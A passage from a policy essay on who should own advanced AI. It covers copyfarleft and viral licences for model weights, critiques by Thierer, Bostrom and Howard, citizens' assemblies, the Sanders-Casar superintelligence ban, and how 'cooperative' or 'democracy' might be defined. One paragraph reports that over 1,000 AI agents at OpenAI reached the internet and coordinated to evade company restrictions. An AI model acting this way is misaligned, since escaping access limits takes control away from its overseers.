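A developer might instead claim copyright by arguing that the weights contain its training data, as a database does. But most developers train on other people's work, and AI companies usually tell courts that their models seldom store any of it. A cooperative that made this argument would also be admitting that its model contained books it had no right to license. American copyright law is unclear on whether weights count as a copy of the works used in training, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative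 AI Models* (2026). If they do, and no exception applies, courts might order the developer to stop distributing the model or even destroy it, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) warns.

CoopCycle doesn't have this problem, because people wrote its code. An AI developer could likewise license the software that runs its model. However, Henderson and Lemley point out that anyone who has the weights can usually write replacement software quite easily.

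Code written by people may also become harder to protect. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites an argument by Bruce Perens, a founder of the open-source movement, that AI will end software licensing. If an AI system can write a working substitute for a program without copying it, a company that dislikes the program's licence can use the substitute instead.

### People who never agreed

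A licence can also be a contract, and the Peer Production License provides for this. That might help if the weights have no copyright, but unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who enter into it.

Suppose Cooperative A lets people download its weights after they accept its terms. Cooperative B accepts, downloads the weights and breaks the terms by posting them on a public website, where Company C finds them. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in a similar way. A can sue B for breach of contract. If copyright protects the weights, A can also sue C for copying them without permission. If it doesn't, C can probably keep using the weights, because it has no contract with A.

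A court might not enforce the contract with B either. Some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows, and others enforce them, so the result could depend on where A sues. Henderson and Lemley add that courts may strike down terms that restrict competition. The Anti-Capitalist licence could be vulnerable to this because its FAQ describes the aim as giving cooperatives and other permitted users "a competitive advantage". A small cooperative with little market power would have a better defence than a dominant company, but less money for legal costs.

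### What a licence holder can do

Where copyright exists, the remedies are strong. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a developer of free software for model railways sued a company that had used his code without giving the required credit. The appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence can be conditions of the copyright permission, so someone who breaks such a condition infringes the copyright. The owner can then ask a court to stop the use as well as award damages. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Court of Milan reached a similar result over an older software licence.

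American courts distinguish these conditions from covenants, which are promises that the owner can enforce only as a contract. A later appeals court ruling, in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), required the broken term to be connected to one of the rights that copyright protects, such as copying. Copyfarleft licences plausibly meet this test, because they make permission to copy depend on who the user is. The Anti-Capitalist licence grants permission "subject to the following conditions", and the Peer Production License has similar wording. Still, the Anti-Capitalist FAQ says that copyright is easier to apply to how people use a work than to who they are, and that nobody has tested the licence in court.

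AI developers have little record of enforcing their terms. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting the leaked LLaMA weights, but gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its model's terms, despite obvious opportunities such as people using image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says the enforceability of open-weight licences is often limited.

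A developer has more control over who uses its model if it keeps the weights and sells access. OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated an American presidential candidate without needing a court order. A cooperative could refuse accounts to companies in the same way, whether or not copyright protected its weights. But it would have to run the model itself, and other cooperatives would depend on it instead of holding their own copies.

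The owner of an openly released model would also struggle to find out who was breaking the licence. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Among chains with a declared licence at every stage, the original type of licence survived to the end in 95.1% of cases for permissive licences such as MIT, but in fewer than 7% for every type that imposed substantial obligations. StarCoder, a popular code-writing model, has a licence that bans certain uses, yet of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 declared a different one. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier audit by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

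The 2026 study compared labels, not the full terms, so these figures don't prove that 93% of users were breaking the law. An application may have a different licence from the model inside it without breaching either. The study also covered only models that disclosed their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But dropped labels matter even where nobody meant to break the rules, because a company that finds a model inside an application marked "MIT" has no reason to suspect that the model was meant only for cooperatives.

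### Companies that train their own models

None of these terms bind a company that trains its own model from scratch. The companies best able to do this are also the ones that a restriction by type of owner most needs to cover.

Excluded companies could also learn from the cooperative's model without copying its weights, by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. Researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model's answers in this way to train a small model called Alpaca. The developer can forbid the practice in its terms, but Henderson and Lemley think the developer probably has no copyright in the answers. If a customer published them, a company that had never accepted the terms could train on them.

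Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextual copyleft*, propose a licence that would reach companies that train their own models. Their Contextual Copyleft AI licence would extend the copyleft obligations of open-source code to any generative model trained on it, so a company that trained a model on the code would have to share that model. Programmers have contributed an enormous amount of public code, so this could give them much more bargaining power than a licence on a single model.

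The proposal works only if training requires the copyright owner's permission, because otherwise a company can ignore the licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception to American copyright, but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, in a settlement approved in July 2026. The piracy ruling does little to protect programmers who post their code publicly, because a company can obtain it without piracy. Another judge, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also ruled for the developer in 2025 but warned that training without permission would often be illegal if authors could show that it harmed the market for their work. The licence might bind some companies, but the American decisions so far give them good reason to think they don't need it.

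Contextual copyleft would also differ from a copyfarleft licence because it would make more models open, and companies as well as cooperatives could use them. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that openness increases the risk of misuse and regard regulation as an essential complement. A cooperative could in principle write a version that allowed only other cooperatives to train on its work, but that version would face the same question about fair use.

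### Viral licences for AI safety

Copyleft is sometimes called viral because its terms spread to each new version of a program. Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, suggest using this feature to spread safety practices instead of open code. Anyone who built on a licensed model would have to accept the same terms, which might include outside audits, safety checks before release or a promise to share very large profits. They also suggest a clause committing developers to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. A committee of safety and policy experts could decide whether someone had broken the licence, and the owner could sue if necessary.

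A safety licence does not restrict ownership. A private company could comply by commissioning an audit, whereas it could comply with the Anti-Capitalist licence only by ceasing to be an ordinary company. Existing developers are therefore much more likely to accept a safety licence, but it is less useful to people who think that private owners should not control advanced AI however well they behave.

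A commenter on the proposal doubted that large developers would accept even these terms, because big companies avoid GPL software and often write their own replacements. The commenter thought few models would be so hard to replace that Google would accept a viral licence to get them. Vendrov and Kozak reply that most of their clauses would burden a company far less than publishing its code. The exception is a clause that would let someone change the terms later. It could be used to require safety measures that nobody has invented yet, but it would give a third party power over the company's future products.

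The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* is an existing viral licence for models, though it promotes openness rather than safety. It counts training a model further, or merging it with another, as modifying it. Anyone who modifies a model and lets people use it over a network must offer them the modified model, but need not release the training data. The licence does not cover a model's output, so it would not directly restrict a company that trained its own model on that output. It describes its rules as both terms of an agreement and conditions of the licence, which gives a developer two legal arguments but does not create a copyright in the weights.

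### Who uses copyfarleft licences

Few people use these licences. The P2P Foundation's entry on Magyar and Kleiner's licence lists eight adopters, including a translation collective and a board game about the commons. LibreCybernetics' *awesome copyfarleft* lists an embroidery program and a map viewer under the Anti-Capitalist licence. In *Co-operative Software Licenses*, a forum contributor named Chris knew of only one copyfarleft program that cooperatives used to run their businesses, CoopCycle's. No developer appears to have released an advanced AI model under such a licence.

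Co-op Cloud, a project that makes software for cooperatives, seriously considered a licence that would exclude conventional companies. In *The licensing thread* (2021), the contributor decentral1se wanted any business that profited from the software to be worker-owned or democratically run. A colleague expected large companies to follow the licence out of caution, and hoped that any small ones that broke it would at least help with testing. The discussion ended when decentral1se wrote that they were "just gonna GPL the world and move on", as nobody had much energy for another approach.

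AI developers mostly choose permissive licences. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found that Apache 2.0, which is similar to the MIT licence, was the most common choice among both companies and individuals who released models, although RAIL licences had a substantial share. A cooperative that released a restricted model would therefore compete with models that anyone can use freely.

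Developers who have already released something under a permissive licence would find it hard to restrict it later. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of Terraform, a tool for managing computer systems. After its owner adopted a more restrictive licence, more than 140 companies moved within six weeks to a free alternative based on the earlier code.

Kleiner himself advises against using the Peer Production License for most software. He thinks it suits things people consume, such as books and music, but not tools they use to produce other things. When a social network pays programmers to improve Linux, for example, cooperatives get a better operating system for free. A copyfarleft licence would discourage the company from contributing. An AI model is also a productive tool, so by this reasoning a cooperative should release it under copyleft and let companies pay for improvements. That makes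 good economic sense, but it would also let companies use a model that some people want to keep from them because it is dangerous.

### Sharing or trading

The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2025) makes the more basic objection that such licences turn sharing into a transaction, because people have to meet the giver's conditions before they can use the gift. He is happy for any organisation, however bad or noble, to use his work, and bans commercial use only so that nobody can charge others for it.

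Downes was answering Belshaw's case for these licences. Belshaw had argued that a ban on all commercial use hurts people it shouldn't. A cooperative may want to let other cooperatives earn a living from its designs but charge manufacturers, which it cannot do with a licence that treats both alike. Downes is right that Belshaw's version involves a transaction, at least for the companies. But if a cooperative earns its income from a model, charging companies may be the only way it can keep offering the model free to everyone else.

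A copyfarleft licence is a much weaker barrier than a law because the rights holder can sell a company separate permission whenever it likes. The Peer Production License expressly reserves the right to release the work on other terms. A cooperative that ran short of money for its next training run would have a strong reason to sell its model to the companies it had meant to exclude.

Some supporters prefer a milder approach, described in the P2P Foundation's *CopyFair License*, that lets any business profit from a shared work if it contributes something in return. Dulong de Rosnay notes that deciding what counts as a fair contribution would require identifying contributors, measuring what each has given and perhaps judging whether it was ethical. A company could offer a cooperative computing time, code or cash, each of which would be hard to compare with a volunteer's year of checking training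 data.

Ralf Schlatterbeck, an Austrian open-source developer, worries about giving anyone the power to sort good users from bad ones. Unhappy contributors to ordinary open-source software can copy it and start a rival project, which discourages the people in charge from abusing their position. An owner who collects fees from companies has a reason to prevent such rival projects. Schlatterbeck also points out that people change jobs, so a programmer who helped write a shared program at a cooperative could lose the right to use it at work after moving to a company.

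## The case against restriction by type of owner

Schlatterbeck worried that copyfarleft licences give somebody the power to sort good users from bad ones. A law that reserved advanced AI for governments and worker cooperatives would give that power to the state and would bind even companies that train their own models. Opponents of such a law disagree about what to do instead. Some would leave AI in private hands under ordinary law, and some would give everybody the most powerful models. Others want citizens to set limits for every developer, and still others want nobody to build the technology at all.

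### Private companies under ordinary law

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks that nobody can know in advance which AI products or designs will succeed, and that the way to find out is to let many companies try and most of them fail. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. If the state owned the developers, even in part, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and Thierer expects them to protect the existing ones.

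Companies would then focus on pleasing officials. Thierer relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to see the existing companies' interests as the public's, because it needs those companies to deliver the service. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold over the Board was too strong for it to be reformed, and he helped abolish it.

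The airlines were closely regulated private companies, so Kahn's experience counts at least as much against licensing private AI laboratories as against replacing them. Thierer cites reports from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that politicians interfere in state-owned companies and sometimes use them to reward allies.

Thierer also fears for free speech, because whoever controls a chatbot can influence what millions of people read. The Trump administration has used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and he expects a government with similar rights over AI companies to pressure them over their models' output. He also cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' jokes. But the government did not own those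 broadcasters, so a state can bully an industry through licensing alone, although ownership would make the bullying easier to hide.

Thierer would use broad taxes to share the wealth and rules that apply to every industry to deal with harm. This is reasonable for most products, because a company that fails loses its investors' money and others learn from the mistake. It is much less reassuring if one failure could start a pandemic, and Thierer says little about how general rules would prevent such a failure.

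### Shares for anyone in the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that private ownership could spread influence more widely than a national project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, pension funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host country, most likely the United States, would set the safety rules and could block a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

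Shareholders would influence the companies by voting. In Bostrom's most detailed example, anyone could buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and class C shares 1,000, and only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could hold them. No country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. A rival such as China could therefore share in the profits of an American AGI and have some say in how the company used it. Bostrom hopes this would give it less reason to race or to sabotage the project.

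Foreign investors would need to believe that the American government would keep its promises. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and designing those in America to run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded signal. If 12 countries had keys and the American data centres needed five signals to run, at least eight countries would have to stop sending theirs to shut them down. MacAskill's treaty would instead give every founding member its own switch.

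Bostrom also argues that private ownership creates a double veto. Both the company and the government can block the release of a private company's model, whereas only the government can block the release of a state project's model. This is a good argument against a state monopoly but not against worker cooperatives, because an independent cooperative under government regulation could also block a release.

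His comparison of inequality is less favourable to cooperatives. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to almost 1 if one person has everything. It equals 1 minus twice the area under a curve that plots the fraction of the total held by the poorest people against the fraction of the population they make up. If a fraction *p* of humanity owns a project in equal parts and everyone else owns nothing, that area is a triangle of size *p*/2, so the coefficient is 1 − *p*.

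| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Shareholders, if holdings match present share ownership worldwide | About 0.90 to 0.92 |
| All Americans equally (4.2% of humanity) | About 0.96 |
| 3,000 members of a worker cooperative equally | Above 0.999 |

The first two figures are Bostrom's, and the third applies his method to a cooperative. They show that equality inside an organisation can coexist with extreme inequality outside it. However, Bostrom's choice of a purely American project for comparison favours his argument, since a project shared by many countries would do better.

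Bostrom's figure for shareholders also describes who would receive money better than who would hold power. If a company issued a million class A shares with one vote each and 1,000 class C shares with 1,000 votes each, the class C holders would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. He says the vote numbers are only illustrative and that he wants both profits and votes to be widely held, but he would also let founders and other "key parties" receive class C shares.

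Even with one vote per share, rich people would have most of the influence. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and three asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom likens the managers to elected representatives, but unlike voters, savers count in proportion to their money, so one with $1 million counts for as much as a thousand with $1,000 each. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

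Some critics object most strongly to the founders and early investors, who bought their shares cheaply and would make a fortune from AGI. Critics who believe these people have endangered everyone by building AI so quickly see the promise not to expropriate them as a reward for it. Bostrom replies that governments should not retrospectively punish people who invested under the existing rules, though they could tax exceptionally large gains more heavily. However, raising the tax would make investors trust the promise less.

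### What American companies have promised

American AI companies already have investors around the world, so their ownership somewhat resembles Bostrom's model, but government rules are much weaker than he wants. Where the law does not limit the companies, the public has to rely on their voluntary promises. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance is "not how this works in any other ...".

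Some of these promises concern when a company should stop development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind, and that OpenAI and Meta made similar statements in 2025. It also says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to follow through. Each promise let the company judge when its own technology had become too dangerous, so a competitor or a member of the public could hardly prove that the company had broken it.

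### Powerful models for everyone

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that confining strong AI to a few licensed bodies would create the imbalance of power that the licences were supposed to prevent. He was criticising a proposal that he expected to favour a few big companies, but his reasoning does not depend on who owns the licensed bodies, so it applies to governments and cooperatives too.

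As with a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will not be used for harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the weights and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot that refuses certain requests. People inside the licensed bodies would still have the full model. They could retrain it for any purpose and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else would grow.

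If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, people who want power will try to get the weights. Some will steal them or bribe an employee, and others will seek jobs at the licensed bodies or at the department that issues the licences. Weights are easy to copy, so some will succeed. Criminals could then have the full model while the people trying to defend themselves had only chatbot access. Replacing companies with public bodies would change who had full access, but everyone else would still lack it, and those who had it might also command an army.

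Howard proposes letting people share powerful models openly and regulating how the models are used. Anyone who used AI to harm others would be liable, and anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and in some cases pass safety checks first. Governments would secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. Howard compares open models to universal education and the vote, which elites once thought too dangerous for ordinary people.

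Training costs have risen since Howard wrote, which strengthens his worry. He put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Two years later, Bostrom wrote that frontier companies' capital needs were soaring into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Few outsiders could now catch up by training their own model.

Events in 2026 have weakened other parts of Howard's argument. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, it emerged that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Howard could answer that running agents inside a company is a use of AI, but a law aimed at finished products would not cover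 that use. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate of less than 1% for the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. That estimate is very hard to defend after the progress of 2026.

Open models would help attackers as well as defenders. In computer security this often works out well, because once somebody finds a flaw, a programmer can fix it and send the fix to everyone, but there is no similarly quick fix for a new biological virus. Howard admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, and argues only that it would be smaller and less intrusive than policing every computer.

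### Limits set by citizens

One Project, a non-profit co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, wants ordinary people to make the rules for all developers. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* addresses the same race that worries supporters of a government monopoly, but proposes to end it with limits on every developer, so that none gains an advantage by hurrying.

Citizens' assemblies would set these limits after hearing from experts. They might, for example, bar companies from releasing any model above a certain risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. A technical body would turn their decisions into tests and standards. Cities and countries would hold assemblies on local matters, and a Global AI Assembly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would decide global ones.

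One Project relies mainly on existing governments to enforce the limits. The states that control the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell to developers who broke the rules. Legislators could use laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and cities could refuse permission for data centres. The United States would have to take part, though China would not, and One Project does not explain how an assembly chosen by lot would make the US government enforce a limit that the president disliked.

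One Project's main precedents are assemblies in Ireland, which broke long political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion, and France's convention on climate policy. It calls the French recommendations "binding", but the government and parliament were free to change them and weakened many. Ireland's assemblies were also advisory, and the constitutional changes needed a referendum. These examples support the claim that ordinary people can deal with difficult questions, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would obey their decisions.

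*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure this difference. Its Democracy Levels describe how much power a company, government or other authority has handed over on a particular kind of decision. The table gives examples for the release of a new model.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The developer decides alone |
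| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, which the developer interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The developer follows the assembly's decision unless it uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The developer must obey, if the decision is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | Every new model above a set capability triggers a binding vote |
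| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such votes take place |

Companies have mostly stayed near the bottom of Ovadya and colleagues' scale. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for an AI model, trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this at L1, along with Meta's Community Forums on AI. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual social media posts, because Meta has to comply. But the Board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make a decision democratic.

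The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, such as whether the participants were representative and well informed, and whether the authority can legally bind itself. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a bad process is risky. They think the case for sharing power is strongest where a decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot easily avoid them. Pandemic risk fits that description better than a chatbot's politeness, which each user can choose.

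The levels apply to any owner. A national laboratory where one minister decides which models to release would be at L0 for that decision, whereas a private company that had bound itself to a citizens' vote would be at L3. Voters could later remove the minister, but they could not undo a release of weights. However, a company's directors are unlikely to give up control over their most profitable product unless the law requires it.

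One Project itself doubts that rules are enough. It also wants the public to hold governing stakes in the large AI companies, through institutions independent of the government of the day. It cites the history of American radio, where Congress declared the airwaves public property in the 1920s and required broadcasters to serve the public interest, but the industry lobbied for decades until those duties meant very little. Thierer draws a different lesson from broadcasting, that licences give officials too much power over companies. Both problems can occur together, since a company the government favours may escape its duties while a critic of the government faces threats.

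### Banning the technology

Some opponents think a change of owner would leave the main problem unsolved. The socialist case against nationalising AI concerns wages. Employers pay for knowledge and skill when they cannot get them more cheaply, which gives skilled workers bargaining power. According to an article in Jacobin, investors spend billions on making computers "know things" because they expect to need less knowledge from people and to keep the savings as profit. If the public owned half the shares, it would receive half the profit, but workers would still have lost their bargaining power. A cooperative that sold the same product to employers would also weaken the bargaining power of workers elsewhere. The article therefore calls for a socialist movement against AI.

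This argument applies only to software that replaces staff. A danger that does not depend on the buyer's motives would justify a wider ban. If researchers cannot control a system more intelligent than they are, they cannot control it in a public laboratory or a cooperative either.

This is the main reason for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. The bill covers three groups of systems, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and Roll Call.

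| System | Definition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| Systems with "precursor characteristics" | Can help to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or change their own functions | Ban |
| Advanced AI | Trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Immediate pause, then federal approval |

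The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model. Sanders's shareholding bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so his pause bill would suspend much of the work on which the value of the shareholding bill's fund depends.

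People who violate either the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year maximum would apply only in some cases. Organisations would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them.

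According to the summary, the ban would bind every "person or entity", and neither the summary nor the press accounts mention an exemption for the government. It is still unclear whether a federal laboratory could build superintelligence, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a law excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The answer would depend largely on what "entity" means. The penalties also suit companies better than public agencies, since a court could not realistically dissolve the Department of Defense. If the ban did not cover the government, it would in effect create a state monopoly on superintelligence. Congress could remove the doubt by naming federal agencies in the definition.

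The definitions may also cover AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors might welcome that, since they cite those systems as proof that companies are losing control. But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, so a court would need to know how much deception or self-modification the bill allows.

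The bill has supporters inside the companies it would restrict, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, but some people who share the sponsors' concerns think it goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and would consider a pause lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but its American ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. Private companies, state laboratories and cooperatives in other countries could meanwhile continue developing it.

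## Deciding which organisations qualify

Sanders and Casar's ban would apply to everybody, so they mainly had to define the technology. A restriction by type of owner also has to define which owners qualify. Its supporters rarely do this, and tend to write as if everyone agreed which organisations count as "governments" and "cooperatives". A company that could make itself fit the definition would keep a very valuable business, so its lawyers would search the wording for ways to qualify.

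### Which governments

A rule that admits "nation states" also admits dictatorships. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The report is from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which classifies countries using the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

| Type of government | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
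|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | Denmark, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | United States, Brazil |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | India, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia |

An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections in which all adults can vote, and the people they elect actually hold power. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive.

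A rule that admits every state would allow the Saudi monarchy to build advanced AI while forbidding a Danish company to do so. Supporters of public ownership usually argue that voters can remove the people in charge, but about three quarters of people live in countries where voters cannot rely on being able to do this. The main reason for preferring governments to companies therefore does not apply to many of the states that would qualify.

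If only democracies qualify, the rule excludes India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan, four of the five most populous countries. In a national law, this would only keep those countries' state-owned laboratories out of the country that passed it. The choice matters more in a treaty like MacAskill's, because the excluded governments would have a strong reason to start a rival project.

The drafters would also have to decide how democratic a country must be to qualify. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, when its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third. A law that required liberal democracy would exclude the country with the most leading AI companies. American elections have so far remained sound, so the United States would pass a test based on elections alone, but that test would not measure whether anyone can restrain a president between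 elections.

Some countries are too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence. Nord and colleagues think that 13 of the democracies, including Kenya and Nigeria, could be autocracies, and that eight of the autocracies, including Mexico and Indonesia, could be democracies. The true number of democracies could therefore be from 74 to 95. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for past years every year, so a government might learn after training a model that it had been ineligible at the time. A legislature could avoid this by listing the eligible countries by name, but it would probably list its allies.

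### Which cooperatives

The word "cooperative" covers many organisations that their workers do not control. In a credit union, the depositors are members and employees do the work. A farm-marketing cooperative sells its members' crops, and *Worker cooperatives and other cooperatives* (2025) points out that those members may be agribusiness corporations. If the law required only that an organisation be a cooperative, three technology companies could set one up, take one vote each and hire staff to build their AI.

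The International Cooperative Alliance has seven principles: open membership, democratic control, economic participation by members, independence, education, cooperation among cooperatives and concern for the community. Governments, trade unions and employers' organisations endorsed the Alliance's standards in a 2002 recommendation of the International Labour Organization, according to CECOP, the European federation of worker cooperatives. The principles are too broad to use as a legal test for who may train a model, since a court could hardly measure concern for the community. They may also change, as the Alliance expects to hold a congress on revising them, most likely in the first half of 2028. A law that referred to the principles without fixing their content would let a private association change who was eligible.

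National laws define worker cooperatives more precisely, but they use different criteria. In a French worker cooperative, the worker-members must hold at least 51% of the capital and 65% of the votes, so outside investors can hold a minority of both. California requires at least 51% of the workers to be members or candidates for membership. Spain's national law generally limits the hours non-members work to 30% of the hours members work, so a cooperative with 100 full-time members could have the equivalent of 30 full-time employees who aren't members. The legal form varies too. French worker cooperatives are legally a kind of company, so a law that barred all "companies" would bar them.

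### Mondragon's members and employees

Mondragon, whose 83 cooperatives are based in Spain's Basque Country, could qualify or not depending on whom the law counts. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives an average workforce of 71,415 but no total for worker-members. The nearest figure is the 30,135 active members of LagunAro, the group's social insurance fund. That equals 42% of the workforce, but it is the number of people insured, not the number of owners.

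Eroski, Mondragon's supermarket business, has more than 28,200 workers, of whom 8,336 are members, so nearly 20,000 are not. Mondragon's industrial cooperatives employ another 9,708 people at factories outside Spain, almost none of whom are members. Non-members therefore make up at least two fifths of Mondragon's workforce. Scholz and Tortorici's claim that non-members are the majority is plausible, but these figures do not prove it.

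Eroski also has more than 1.4 million consumer-members, according to its *Memoria corporativa 2025*. It began as a consumer cooperative in 1969 and gave its workers a share of the ownership in 1980. It fails both parts of the cooperative movement's standard for worker cooperatives, because most of its workers are not members and workers make up less than 1% of its members. The International Cooperative Alliance invites mixed cooperatives of this kind to apply the standard as far as possible. That works for a voluntary declaration, but a law has to determine whether they qualify.

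Even full members vote on only some decisions. For *Democratic Innovation in Mondragon*, Frey, Gnisa and Lopez (2026) interviewed eight people, including staff at a car-parts cooperative with about 4,000 workers worldwide. Its members elect a council that appoints the top managers, and every four years they vote on a plan for new technology. They approved a new factory and a move into parts for electric cars, but engineers then chose the equipment for melting aluminium without consulting the people who would use it. When a recycling process filled the workplace with fumes, an elected workers' council objected and the engineers changed the process, although the council had no formal power to make them.

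Frey and colleagues argue that leaving technical choices to experts makes democracy less burdensome, though only one of their interviewees had a background in production work. In an AI cooperative run this way, members might approve a four-year plan to build larger models but never vote on whether to release one.

### A draft definition

A short statute might read:

1. Nobody may train or run an advanced AI model except under a certificate.
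2. Only a public body or a worker cooperative may hold a certificate.
3. A public body is an organisation that belongs entirely to one or more governments, each chosen by voters in free and fair multiparty elections within the past six years.
4. A worker cooperative is an organisation in which most workers are members, most members are workers, and the members elect the board with one vote each.

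This test would exclude OpenAI, Google and the Chinese government, and admit an ordinary American federal laboratory. It works less well for organisations that mix public, cooperative and private elements.

### Public laboratories with private partners

A laboratory owned by an elected government qualifies even if a private contractor runs it, as contractors did at the Atomic Energy Commission's plants. This is because the government holds the certificate and the contractor works under it. An AI company could exploit this by selling its laboratory to a ministry for a token price in return for a 30-year contract to run it and sell access to the models. The laboratory would keep the same managers and products, and the company would keep most of the profits.

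To prevent this, the law could require the agency itself to decide what to train and release. The contractor would receive a fixed fee and no rights in the model, and the agency could end the contract at short notice. The government would then need enough of its own experts to judge the contractor's advice, and the best companies might refuse to work on those terms. MacAskill's project would also lose the option of passing the commercial rights to a company.

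A company in which the public holds half the shares does not qualify, because governments do not own all of it. Under this draft, even if Senator Sanders's fund owned half of OpenAI, the company would still have to stop training advanced models. MacAskill's project would lose its certificate as soon as a private company bought any of its equity.

Investors could get round the requirement for full public ownership by, for example, transferring all the shares to the government in exchange for a loan that paid them half of the profits and let them veto new products. The law could prevent this by banning outsiders from holding vetoes or receiving payments linked to profit, but taxpayers would then have to bear all the risk of a very expensive business or borrow at ordinary interest.

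The requirement also excludes some organisations that supporters would probably want to admit. A laboratory owned half by a city and half by a worker cooperative would fail both definitions, even though either owner alone could own all of it. Such partnerships are realistic, since CICOPA notes that some social cooperatives have public authorities as members. An amendment could admit any organisation whose owners all qualify, but two equal owners can reach deadlock, and each can blame the other for a bad decision.

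### Hired staff, subsidiaries and rented computers

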